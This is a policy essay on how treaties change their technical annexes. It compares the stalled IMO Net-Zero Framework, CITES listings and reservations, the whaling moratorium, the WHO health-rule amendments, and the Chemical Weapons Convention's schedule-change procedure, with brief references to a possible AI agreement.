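The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University reports that environmental groups and states exposed to climate change criticised the framework because they wanted a levy on all emissions, while the American government called it a global carbon tax that favoured China. The framework is also a fair test of what belongs in a technical annex, because the same few numbers set a fuel standard and determine how much shipowners pay.

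### From approval to adjournment

The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Approval only allowed the Secretary-General to circulate the text for the required six months, so adoption still needed a second vote. The supporters had 80% of the 79 votes, but ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* puts their share at 89% among the parties to Annex VI that voted. The figures probably differ because some of the opponents had never joined Annex VI. Only its parties could vote on adoption, which required a two-thirds majority, so the supporters had reason to feel comfortable.

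Opponents used the six months to work against the draft. In August the United States rejected it, calling it a tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organisation", as quoted in Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the United States also outlined possible measures against countries that supported the framework. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela and others submitted an analysis of the framework's effect on commodity prices. King & Spalding also notes a complaint that the text left the IMO's secretariat to define important parts of the later rules, which is the previous section's worry about delegation applied one level lower, to the secretariat.

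The committee opened an extraordinary session in London on 14 October 2025 to consider adoption. BIMCO (2025), an international association of shipowners, reported that the objections were stronger than anyone had heard before. Someone then proposed that the committee use its power under Article 16 to require express acceptance. Many states supported this, while others insisted that the IMO follow its usual practice.

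BIMCO does not name the state that made the proposal, but it most likely came from the American and Saudi side. According to the headline of ship.energy's *IMO Net-Zero Framework progresses despite US- and Saudi-led derailing attempts* (2025), dated 15 October, those two governments led the efforts to stop the framework that week. This evidence is circumstantial, and the "many" supporters of the switch may have included states with a genuine constitutional concern.

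There was a reasonable argument for the switch. Some governments thought that an economic measure went beyond the scope of MARPOL, and Article 16 requires an annex amendment to relate to the substance of its annex. The IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this purpose if they chose to. A government that doubted this could argue that if the measure was closer to a new treaty than to an amendment, it should need the same kind of consent as a new treaty.

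The switch to explicit acceptance would also have suited anyone who wanted the framework to fail quietly. It could not have taken effect until two thirds of the parties to Annex VI, with half of world tonnage, had completed their domestic procedures and submitted acceptances. A Brazilian negotiator, quoted in a news report that Little Bunker (2025) reposted, replied that tacit acceptance had been the default since 1973 because explicit acceptance "simply does not work". The record of the 1954 and 1960 conventions supports his point.

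The committee never voted on adoption. Singapore suggested a twelve-month delay, according to a statement by Vanuatu's climate minister in India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote on it. On 17 October the motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The 57 votes were 54% of those cast, so a simple majority was evidently enough.

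Open opponents of the framework had included the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia, and open supporters had included China, the European Union, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The Maritime Executive reports that many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay. Adjournment appealed to them because it displeased Washington less than a vote for the framework would have, and it did not reject the proposal outright.

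Supporters also had to consider that a narrow win could be overturned. The Maritime Executive points out that states with half of the registered tonnage could do this by objecting in writing. Liberia was already opposed, which made this a real possibility. An objection by a third of the parties would also have overturned the result.

### The year of delay

The committee's next regular session ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026. In March, the United States had filed a paper asking the IMO to end consideration of the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) also describes a joint position by oil producers, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, that any measure should rest on consensus, in effect a stricter adoption rule than the treaty's. The framework remained unchanged, but the committee set up a working group and allowed members to submit new amendments to it.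 Nearly 100 delegations spoke, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), and the resumed extraordinary session was provisionally set for 4 December.

At the same meeting the committee adopted an emission control area for the north-east Atlantic, stretching from Portugal to Greenland. Ships there will have to use fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the area enters into force on 1 September 2027. Its limits apply a year later. Entry into force comes exactly sixteen months after the end of the session, the shortest time that Article 16 allows. The amendment was more than clerical, because it imposes real fuel costs.

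The working group's first meeting, in early September, left the framework largely intact despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). The second, from 23 to 27 November, ended without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some states refused to let the group recognise it formally. According to a University College London readout described in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the states that spoke still backed the April 2025 design. A minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single target instead of the design's two.

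The legal argument about scope also returned. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now maintained that Annex VI could not include any mechanism with mandatory contributions. If they are right, states would need a new annex or a separate treaty, and MARPOL requires express acceptance for a new annex. This interpretation of Annex VI would therefore have much the same effect as the procedural proposal of October 2025, which sought a decision to require express acceptance.

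When the regular committee met on 30 November, the IMO extended its session to 4 December, which used up the day set aside for the adoption vote and pushed any adoption into 2027. On 3 December, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported that negotiations would continue in 2027 on a revised proposal that reopened the fuel targets and changed the two-tier structure, and that the expected start would move from 2027 to 2029. This still needed the committee's approval of its report the next day. According to Blueconomy's *Decarbonizzazione dello shipping, Vanuatu accusa la «mafia del petrolio»* (2026), the closing plenary also had to decide whether to recall the extraordinary session in 2027 or take a different legal route. The original text could still formally be adopted, but Schuler thought this increasingly unlikely.

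The pressure on governments had continued throughout. *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Shah) reports that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told the *Financial Times* she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so its own objection would carry little tonnage. Large registries are sensible targets for pressure because they have both votes and tonnage, and their customers can leave. Vanuatu's representative accused an "oil mafia" of obstructing the talks.

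### Failure, or a fight at an earlier stage

Tacit acceptance arguably failed when it mattered. It was meant to keep shipping rules up to date, but twenty months after the committee approved the framework by a large majority, states had not voted on adoption. The two-thirds rule was also weaker in practice than on paper. Cyprus Mail reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, wanted to avoid another divisive vote because governments would still have to write guidelines and build an inspection system together afterwards. If members use their majority only when hardly anyone objects, a determined minority has something close to a veto.

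The other reading is that the procedure was never used, because tacit acceptance begins after adoption and the opponents prevented adoption. On this view, they fought so hard in October 2025 because they knew that tacit acceptance would work.

The position of the undecided states supports the second reading. If the committee had adopted the framework and the 21 states that abstained on the adjournment had continued to do nothing, tacit acceptance would have bound those that were parties to Annex VI. Under express acceptance, their inaction would have counted against the framework, possibly for years. Opponents can let a text pass and wait under express acceptance, but under tacit acceptance they must defeat it before adoption or persuade a third of the parties, or parties with half of the tonnage, to object in writing. The attempt to switch rules makes little sense unless its backers understood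 this difference.

The Atlantic control area supports the same conclusion. The same committee adopted it in the same week under the same article, and it is on the fastest schedule the treaty permits. The difference between the two cases was the amount of money at stake and the opposition of a powerful government.

Still, the second reading supports tacit acceptance less than it may appear to. The IMO's 18 to 24 months count from adoption, so they exclude the time states take to reach adoption. If tacit acceptance makes opponents fight harder before adoption, it loses some of the time it saves afterwards, at least for contested changes. It's impossible to know how much time was lost that way here. Under express acceptance, the committee might have adopted the framework in October 2025, but the later enlargements of the IMO Council give little reason to think that two thirds of the parties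 would have accepted it by 2029.

The procedure itself also added some delay. Dominguez explained that editorial corrections can go through at once, but substantive changes must circulate for another six months before adoption. Every concession that might win over a reluctant state therefore means another six-month wait. A compromise in the spring of 2027 could not become law before early 2029, even if nobody objected, because it would need six months for circulation, ten for acceptance and six more before entry into force.

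## Majority votes with a right to opt out: wildlife trade, whaling and health rules

Under the maritime conventions, enough objections can stop an amendment that a majority has already adopted. Under other treaties, outvoted states can only opt out of the amendment. A state that opts out is still bound by the rest of the treaty.

Supporters of this design think a majority should decide whether to change a list, so that one reluctant government can't keep a rule from others that want it, and each state should decide whether to be bound by the change. The design seems to suit long lists best, because a government may agree with thousands of entries but object strongly to three. Without an opt-out, it could only comply with those three, obstruct them or leave the treaty.

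### How CITES changes its lists

The best-known example is the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES). It dates from 1973 and has 185 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Article II lets states authorise trade in them only in "exceptional circumstances" (University of Oslo, *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*). Each import needs a permit from the importing country, which may not issue one for mainly commercial purposes. Appendix II covers species that unregulated trade could endanger. Companies may still sell these, but the exporting country must first find that the export won't harm the species' survival. Appendix III covers species that one country protects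 at home and for which it wants other countries' help in controlling trade.

Any party may propose a change to Appendix I or II at the conference of the parties, which meets about every three years. It must send the text to the secretariat at least 150 days before the meeting. The secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies, and circulates their responses at least 30 days before the meeting. Under Article XV, as reproduced in Lexmea's *CITES Convention (1973, as amended)*, adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions. The change enters into force 90 days after the meeting.

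A two-thirds majority of the votes cast can be less than half of the parties. Scanlon, who used to run the CITES secretariat, and Zhou give the example of the requiem sharks, which the previous conference listed by 88 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions. The proposal needed only 78 of the 117 votes cast, and its 88 supporters were less than half of the 184 parties at the time.

During the same 90 days, any party may enter a reservation, the treaty's name for an opt-out. Until it withdraws the reservation, the state counts as a non-party for trade in that species. But other parties must still apply the treaty when they trade with it, so it can't sell an Appendix I species commercially to a country that accepts the listing. It can trade freely only with non-parties and with states that have made the same reservation. Norway and Japan both have reservations on minke whales, which allows Norwegian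 companies to sell whale meat to Japan.

Fish from the high seas are an exception. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2019) defines "trade" to include bringing home an animal caught in waters outside any state's jurisdiction. Only one country takes part in that kind of trade, so that country's reservation can remove the restriction completely.

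Between conferences, parties can change Appendices I and II by post. The secretariat circulates the proposal and its own recommendations, and the parties have 60 days to comment. The secretariat then circulates the replies, and if nobody objects within 30 days, the amendment enters into force 90 days later, except for states that make reservations. The process can take little more than six months.

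A single objection to a postal proposal forces a vote, in which at least half the parties must take part within 60 days. With 185 parties, that means 93 replies. If enough parties reply, the proposal needs two thirds of the votes for and against to be adopted. If too few reply, it waits for the next conference. Although silence helps a proposal that nobody opposes, it therefore makes adoption less likely once a party has objected.

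A single country can add a species to Appendix III without a vote if it already regulates that species at home. The listing takes effect 90 days after the secretariat notifies the parties. The country can also withdraw its request, as the Dominican Republic did with the American eel. It asked for the listing in October 2025, with effect from 7 January 2026, and withdrew the request four days before that date, according to a notice from Japan's trade ministry (METI, *ワシントン条約附属書Ⅲから Anguilla rostrata（アメリカウナギ）追加掲載が撤回されました*, 2026). This power is fairly harmless because most of the burden falls on the country that uses it. Its own exports need a permit, while exports of the same species from other countries need only a certificate of origin.

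### The criteria and the votes

The treaty text gives no numbers for how rare a species must be. The parties adopted detailed criteria in a 1994 resolution and have revised them since. A species qualifies for Appendix I only if international trade affects or may affect it and it meets at least one of three biological criteria: a small population, a restricted range or a marked decline.

The resolution suggests numerical guidelines for what counts as a marked decline. For commercially fished species that reproduce slowly, the guideline is a fall to about 15–20% of the historical level. For species that reproduce quickly, it is 5–10%, because they can recover from lower numbers.

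A species belongs in Appendix II if regulating its trade is necessary to keep it from qualifying for Appendix I in the near future, or to prevent harvesting from threatening its survival. Parties may also list a healthy species because customs officers can't tell it from a threatened one. These "look-alike" listings can cover a great many species. According to *Fifty years of CITES listings*, a study of how parties made and assessed proposals, listings of whole groups such as a genus or family account for 99% of the species in Appendix II.

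Delegates get advice on each proposal from the secretariat, and from the conservation union IUCN and the wildlife trade monitor TRAFFIC, which publish a joint analysis against the criteria. For marine species, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also convenes an expert panel. But *Informing CITES Parties*, by Friedman, Braccini and colleagues, notes that delegations differ greatly in their experience of marine species. Five months is also a short time to assess a family of deep-sea sharks that few people have counted, and experts have suggested a longer assessment period and a chance to rebut evidence.

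Parties often vote in line with the advice, but not always. *Fifty years of CITES listings* found that support from the secretariat and from IUCN and TRAFFIC strongly predicted the adoption of Appendix II proposals. Parties still adopted many such listings without that support, even under the current criteria. Of the proposals resubmitted after failing, 77% eventually succeeded, typically after three or four conferences. This may be because the evidence improved or because opponents grew tired of resisting.

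The marine proposals at the conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025 allow a direct comparison between the FAO panel's verdicts and the votes. FAO (2025) published the verdicts on eleven of the proposals. *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces of bad news* (2025), by Robin des Bois, a French environmental group that favours the listings, reports most of the votes. Vote counts below are given in the order for, against, abstaining.

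| Proposal | FAO panel: criteria met? | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I | No | 110–22–6 | Adopted |
| Manta and devil rays to Appendix I | No, insufficient evidence of decline | Consensus | Adopted |
| Whale shark to Appendix I | No | Consensus | Adopted |
| School shark and smoothhounds in Appendix II | No | Consensus | Adopted |
| Gulper sharks in Appendix II | No, insufficient evidence of decline | 119–19–6 | Adopted |
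| Zero export quota for wild guitarfish | No, insufficient evidence of decline | 105–23–7 | Adopted |
| Zero export quota for wild wedgefish | No, insufficient evidence of decline | 118–20–2 | Adopted |
| Golden sandfish, a sea cucumber, in Appendix II | Yes | Consensus | Adopted |
| All freshwater eels of the genus *Anguilla* in Appendix II | No | 35–100–8 | Rejected |
| *Actinopyga* sea cucumbers in Appendix II | No | 50–76–9 | Rejected |
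| Dried South African abalone in Appendix II | No | Not reported | Not listed |

The parties and the FAO panel agreed on only four of the eleven proposals. In four of the seven disagreements, the panel's reason was a lack of evidence that the animals had declined. Governments can reasonably differ on whether to list a species in that situation, depending on how cautious they are. The parties also had other advisers, so voting against the panel's advice did not necessarily mean rejecting the science.

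Japan helped pay for the panel's meeting and opposed several of the listings. That alone is poor evidence that the panel was biased. The only proposal the panel supported was to list the golden sandfish, which Japan also opposed.

The eel vote shows that parties consider more than biology. The European Union argued that all the eels met the look-alike criteria. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), opponents replied that some unlisted populations were healthy and that rapid identification tests were available. They also cited enforcement problems and harm to livelihoods, although the listing criteria do not cover livelihoods. After the proposal failed, the parties adopted a resolution on making the eel trade legal, sustainable and traceable, which requires much less of them than a listing would.

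The list is also hard to shrink. *Fifty years of CITES listings* found that under 2% of listed species have ever been removed, and no species listed in about the last 30 years has moved to a weaker appendix or off the list. The Samarkand conference did remove the Caribbean monk seal from Appendix I, but the last reliable sighting of one was in 1952. A government that loses a vote on a new listing can't count on a later conference to reverse it, so its right to opt out matters more.

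### The oceanic whitetip shark

The oceanic whitetip is a shark that lives in the open sea. Tuna boats catch it by accident, and traders want its large fins. It was already in Appendix II when eighteen countries, the European Union and the United Kingdom proposed moving it to Appendix I, which would end commercial trade.

Proposals were due on 27 June 2025, 150 days before the conference opened. On 4 July the CITES Secretariat announced in *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025) that it had received the proposals, and the FAO's panel began work three days later. The panel recalculated the decline reported in IUCN's Red List assessment of the shark and concluded that the shark did not meet the criteria for Appendix I.

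Japan and China spoke against the proposal in the committee debate. The committee voted by secret ballot, and 110 of the 132 votes for or against were in favour (83%). The conference ended on 5 December. The listing took effect 90 days later, on 5 March 2026, a little over eight months after the deadline for proposals (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II*, 2026). For some other species, the parties agreed to a later date, 5 June 2027, which gave governments 18 months to prepare.

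Some jurisdictions took longer to update their own laws. The Swiss rules changed on 1 May, according to Bundesamt für Lebensmittelsicherheit und Veterinärwesen's *CoP20 de la CITES*. The European Union had co-sponsored the proposal, but its regulation carrying out the Samarkand decisions took effect only on 29 June, nearly four months after the listings entered into force internationally, according to Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in Kraft* (2026).

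Japan opted out by entering reservations on the oceanic whitetip, the manta and devil rays, the whale shark and the gulper sharks, according to the trade ministry's *ワシントン条約第20回締約国会議における附属書改正における留保及び決議・決定の採択結果を踏まえた国内制度の改正について* (METI, 2026). The conference moved eleven marine species to Appendix I, two sharks and nine rays, according to a letter from the CITES Secretariat (2026), and Japan's reservations cover all of them.

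Japan will still apply Appendix II procedures to those eleven species, as a CITES resolution recommends in such cases, so Japanese traders will need permits much as they did before the conference. Japan will have no CITES import controls on the gulper sharks, which were not on any list before. The reservations may have little practical effect on the oceanic whitetip, because the regional tuna bodies already forbid their members' boats to keep it. Japan has long argued that fisheries bodies, rather than CITES, should manage commercial fish, and it probably entered the reservations as much on that principle as because of any demand for fins.

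Japan also let the ray and whale shark listings pass by consensus, then opted out of them. Opponents of the shipping framework had a strong reason to fight it before adoption, but Japan lost little by letting these listings through. It still fought some proposals, including the eel listing, for which it requested a secret ballot. Eel dealers depend on foreign suppliers, and a reservation by Japan would not have exempted those suppliers from the listing.

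Indonesia used a reservation to opt out of the zero export quotas for guitarfish and wedgefish for 24 months so that it could complete its national preparations. The reservation is treated as withdrawn from 5 December 2027, according to a notice from the Swiss foreign ministry, which keeps the treaty's records (Département fédéral des affaires étrangères, *Réserves à l'égard des amendements à l'Annexe II par l'Indonésie*, 2026). Two years of exports could still do real damage to depleted fish populations. But a reservation with an end date is far easier to defend than an indefinite one, and a treaty could require every opt-out to have an end date.

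### The whaling moratorium

Whaling is the hardest case for opt-outs, because the states that opted out included the largest commercial whalers. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 has a technical annex, the Schedule, which sets catch limits and seasons and lists protected species. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member state has one vote, can amend the Schedule by three quarters of the votes cast for and against.

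Under the whaling convention, an amendment takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies the members. If any member objects in that time, the amendment is delayed another 90 days for everyone, and other members can object during the delay. It then binds all the members that have not objected. CITES has no second period, so a state that would accept a limit only if its competitors did has to guess what they will do. The whaling procedure lets it see the first objections before it decides. This protects a state from being undercut, but one objection can lead to others.

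In July 1982 the commission set the catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, one more than the 24 votes needed. The decision was formally an ordinary change to numbers in an annex, but it closed an industry, and the commission's scientific committee had not recommended a general ban. Many of the states in the majority hunted no whales, and some had joined the convention only a few years earlier, so whaling governments could fairly complain that states with nothing to lose had outvoted them.

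Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium, so its zero catch limits did not bind them. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted against it but did not object. If nothing else had happened, the moratorium would mostly have bound countries that did little or no whaling.

Pressure from outside the convention changed that. Under American law, a country would lose at least half its fishing rights in US waters if the US government certified that the country's nationals were undermining the whaling convention. Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988 in return for an American promise not to certify it. Environmental groups sued to force certification, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), and Japan withdrew its objection and stopped commercial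 whaling as agreed. Peru had already withdrawn its objection in 1983. The Soviet Union ended its commercial whaling in 1987 but kept its objection, which Russia still has.

Norway paused commercial whaling in the late 1980s and resumed in 1993 under its objection. It still legally kills several hundred minke whales a year and remains a member of the commission.

Iceland, having missed the chance to object to the moratorium, left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, which the commission accepted by 19 votes to 18. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. To enforce a deadline for objections, a treaty would need a rule against leaving and rejoining with a reservation, since a country that missed the deadline could otherwise opt out that way.

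After withdrawing its objection, Japan issued permits for scientific whaling, which the convention allows, and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

The evidence partly supports each side. The opt-outs let the main whaling nations avoid the rule, and most of the early progress came from American threats rather than from the procedure. But Norway kept its opt-out and stayed, while Iceland and Japan had none when they left, which is roughly what one would expect if opt-outs prevent exits. Three countries are too few to prove much, though, and Japan stayed for three decades without an opt-out while scientific permits gave it another way to hunt.

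### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations are binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on detecting and reporting outbreaks. When the World Health Assembly adopts regulations or amendments, the WHO's constitution makes them binding on every member that does not reject them in time. A member can also make a reservation to part of an amendment.

A government that dislikes one paragraph in a package of amendments may find it easier to reject the whole package than to make a reservation to that paragraph. A rejection takes effect without anyone's approval, but if a third of the other states object to a reservation, the Assembly can end up voting on whether the reservation is compatible with the purpose of the regulations.

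Members proposed more than 300 changes in the negotiations after COVID-19, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus. The amendments created a new category of "pandemic emergency" for the most serious crises. The WHO's director-general notified the states on 19 September 2024, which started the period for refusing the amendments. Britain had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject or enter reservations to any of them, according to a written answer from the UK Parliament. Britain accepted them all, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025.

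The Assembly set the ten-month limit by amendment in 2022. Members previously had 18 months to reject an amendment, and Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia kept that longer period by rejecting the change. The 2024 amendments therefore had different deadlines for different states. This sort of confusion is likely when a treaty lets states opt out of changes to its amendment procedure, and it would be worse if states later used the longer period to delay something urgent.

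The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline. ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report, notes that the amendments had passed by consensus the year before. The Biden administration had joined that consensus, but the Trump administration rejected the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty. Italy also sent a rejection.

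From the American point of view, the procedure worked well because an elected government could refuse a text that its predecessor had supported. The other states lost less than if the United States could have blocked the amendments, since the new rules took effect among them on time. But an outbreak that begins in a state not bound by the new rules can still spread to states that are.

This case provides little evidence about whether opt-outs keep countries from leaving. The United States announced its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, six months before it rejected the amendments, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Its complaint was with the organisation itself, so the right to refuse particular amendments evidently could not keep it in.

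### Whether opt-outs are worth their cost

Critics say that opt-outs let the states that matter most avoid the rules. The states that would have to change their behaviour the most have the strongest reason to opt out. Suppose ten countries catch a fish and two of them take 80% of the catch. If the other eight cut their catch by half and the two opt out, the total falls by only 10%. It falls by less if the two then catch some of the fish that the others leave.

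Another objection is political. Scanlon and Zhou ask whether parties that voted against a listing will comply with it or enter reservations that may undermine it. They also question how firmly the parties support a listing that fewer than half of them voted for. A majority can pass a strict rule more easily when the states it would burden can opt out, but the rule may then protect marine species less than its text suggests.

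Defenders of reservations usually reply that the realistic alternative is for a state to leave the treaty. A state that leaves CITES escapes the rules on more than 40,000 species, while Japan's latest reservations cover fewer than 30 sharks and rays. A state that stays also continues to report its trade, attend the meetings and hear complaints about its reservation, which it can withdraw at any time. At the 2019 conference in Geneva, Ivonne Higuero, the CITES secretary-general, told Maron and Fobar (2019) that she sensed "a bitterness" among the delegates. Votes had often split along political, economic and geographic lines, and several southern African governments talked of leaving. They stayed and entered reservations instead, including on the giraffe.

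CITES has rarely lost members. The United Arab Emirates left in 1988 and returned in 1990, and states that lost votes have never left in large numbers. It is uncertain how much of this is due to reservations, because states also have another reason to stay. Parties would still demand comparable documents from a state outside the treaty, so a state that left would lose its vote without gaining much freedom to trade.

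Opt-outs also do little for a state that wants a looser rule. At Samarkand, southern African countries asked to reopen limited trade in ivory and rhino horn, and the parties refused by secret ballot, according to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20*. Reservations could not have helped them much, because the deadline for entering them on the old listings had passed, and even a valid reservation would not have opened the markets of countries that accept those listings. Governments in this position have the most reason to resent the majority, but under the procedure they can only seek another vote in three years.

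The critics' argument is strongest where a state can do the harmful thing without help from other countries. Opting out of a tortoise listing achieves little for a seller if the buyer's country accepts the listing, but a whaling fleet that sells to its home market doesn't need a foreign buyer. A state that trained a powerful AI model on its own chips wouldn't need outside help either, and a single dissenter could matter even more in that case.

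## A council's recommendation that stands unless a state objects: the chemical weapons schedules

A government can make nerve agents without foreign help, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does not let parties opt out of changes to its lists of chemicals. A council of 41 parties examines each proposed change and recommends adopting or rejecting it. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference of the parties decides. Either way, the result binds all parties, of which there were 193 in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

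The argument for this design is that most technical changes interest very few governments, so a small council can study them properly and spare the others a debate. A government outside the council can still insist on a debate if it sees a problem. A single list matters because countries rely on each other's declarations. If governments could opt out of changes, one with a secret weapons programme could keep its own agent off its list.

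The procedure's weak point is that it can bind a state without its consent. A state that objects but loses at the conference must still accept the change, even if its legislature never approved it, or leave the treaty.

### What the schedules trigger

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their intended use, whether or not they appear on its schedules. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a use that the convention allows and holds only the kinds and amounts which that use requires. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to use chlorine but prohibits filling an artillery shell with it. A laboratory that claimed to be testing antidotes would struggle to justify a tonne of nerve agent, because the tests would need far less.

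The schedules are three lists in the convention's Annex on Chemicals. They determine what governments must routinely declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, and which sites its inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals known to have been developed or used as weapons, plus the key ingredients for the last stage of making them, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War and now used to make plastics.

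The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the consequences of a Schedule 1 listing, which are the heaviest of any schedule. A country may work with these chemicals at one small production facility, one facility for research on protection against chemical weapons, and any number of sites for medical, pharmaceutical or other research. At least 180 days before a new site starts work, the government must declare the site's location and give a detailed technical description. It must also agree inspection terms with the OPCW and accept an initial inspection. Each year it must report the site's past and planned activities, and it must notify the OPCW of any transfer of the chemicals to another country.

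Schedules 2 and 3 impose lighter duties, mainly on chemical plants that handle more than a set quantity. Governments must still declare these plants' expected activities every year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reminded them.

An outdated schedule weakens declarations and inspections but leaves the ban intact. If a laboratory made a small amount of an unlisted nerve agent to test antidotes, its government would not have to declare the work under Schedule 1, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. Making the same agent as a weapon would still be illegal.

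Officials can't rely on the general purpose criterion alone, because a customs officer can't see what a buyer intends to do with a chemical. Lists help, but Kelle points out that these are also hard for non-chemists to use. Some entries cover a whole family of molecules, so an official may need software or a chemist to tell whether a substance belongs to it.

### The steps in Article XV

The procedure for changing the schedules is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XV, which one draft agreement on AI cites as a model. Any party may propose a change by sending the text and supporting information to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General must promptly pass them on to all the parties and to the 41-member Executive Council, and has 60 days to evaluate every possible consequence for the convention and how it works.

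The Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The Director-General's 60 days run during the same period, so the two stages together take about three months. Parties must acknowledge receipt of the recommendation within ten days. This is a sensible precaution when silence counts as acceptance, although an official can acknowledge the document without any minister reading it.

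If no state objects within the next 90 days, the Council's recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt the proposal or reject it. A single state can therefore keep alive a proposal that the Council opposes as easily as it can delay one that the Council supports.

If a state objects, the Conference of all the parties decides the proposal at its next session "as a matter of substance". If the parties cannot reach consensus, they have 24 hours for further talks, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. The Conference passed its budget this way in November 2019, by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China among those opposed, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports for a network of non-governmental groups. A state that objects under Article XV can therefore force a debate on the proposal but cannot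 veto it.

An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period. No state has to ratify it. If nobody objects, the process takes 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force, or 360 days in total.

If a state objects, the change must also wait for the Conference, which normally meets once a year. It should still take effect within about two years of being proposed, if the Conference approves it at the first opportunity. A special session could shorten the wait. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in its section *The Conference of the States Parties*, allows one within 30 days if the Council asks, or if a member asks with the support of a third of the others. That support would be hard to collect for most technical changes, but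 the Council could request a session on its own in an emergency.

### Who decides whether a change is technical

Ordinary amendments to the convention are very difficult to pass. They need a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties ask for it within 30 days. A majority of all the parties, currently 97, must vote in favour, and none against. After that, every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment before it binds anyone. If a change is classed as technical instead, no single state can veto it.

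All changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, follow the simpler procedure. Changes to other annexes follow it only if they relate solely to administrative or technical matters.

Article XV also names parts of the annexes that can't be changed through this procedure. These include the rules for challenge inspections, which let one party demand a short-notice inspection of another, and two sections of the annex on confidentiality. The negotiators evidently didn't want a majority to change these without the consent of the states it outvoted. The US Senate protected missile defence in a similar way when it approved New START. Naming the sensitive subjects in advance is probably safer for a cautious state than relying on later delegates to agree on what "technical" means.

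For everything else, the Council considers whether a change is technical when it makes its recommendation. If a state objects, the Conference decides both that question and the merits of the proposal. Article XV does not provide for review by a court or independent lawyers. Two thirds of the voting parties can therefore decide that a change is technical and adopt it, even if the other third thinks it needs a full amendment.

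A majority can also give the organisation new powers without using Article XV. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Supporters said the convention already allowed this, while opponents including Russia, China, Iran and Syria questioned whether such a decision was legitimate without consensus. Nigeria suggested that it would have been better to use the amendment provisions of Article XV. If states had treated the proposal as an ordinary amendment, any one of its opponents could have defeated it.

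### Two small changes before 2018

The simpler procedure was first used on the Verification Annex, which contains the rules for declarations and inspections. One of the first uses concerned saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories use in tiny amounts for medical research and diagnosis. Governments had to give 30 days' notice before sending any amount abroad. In September 1998 the OPCW's staff invited ten scientists to discuss its legitimate uses, and eight presented papers, according to OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). The scientists also discussed how the transfer rules affected their work.

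The resulting change entered into force on 31 October 1999. For medical and diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams, a government may now give notice as late as the time of the transfer. This loosened a control, so a quick procedure does not always make a treaty stricter.

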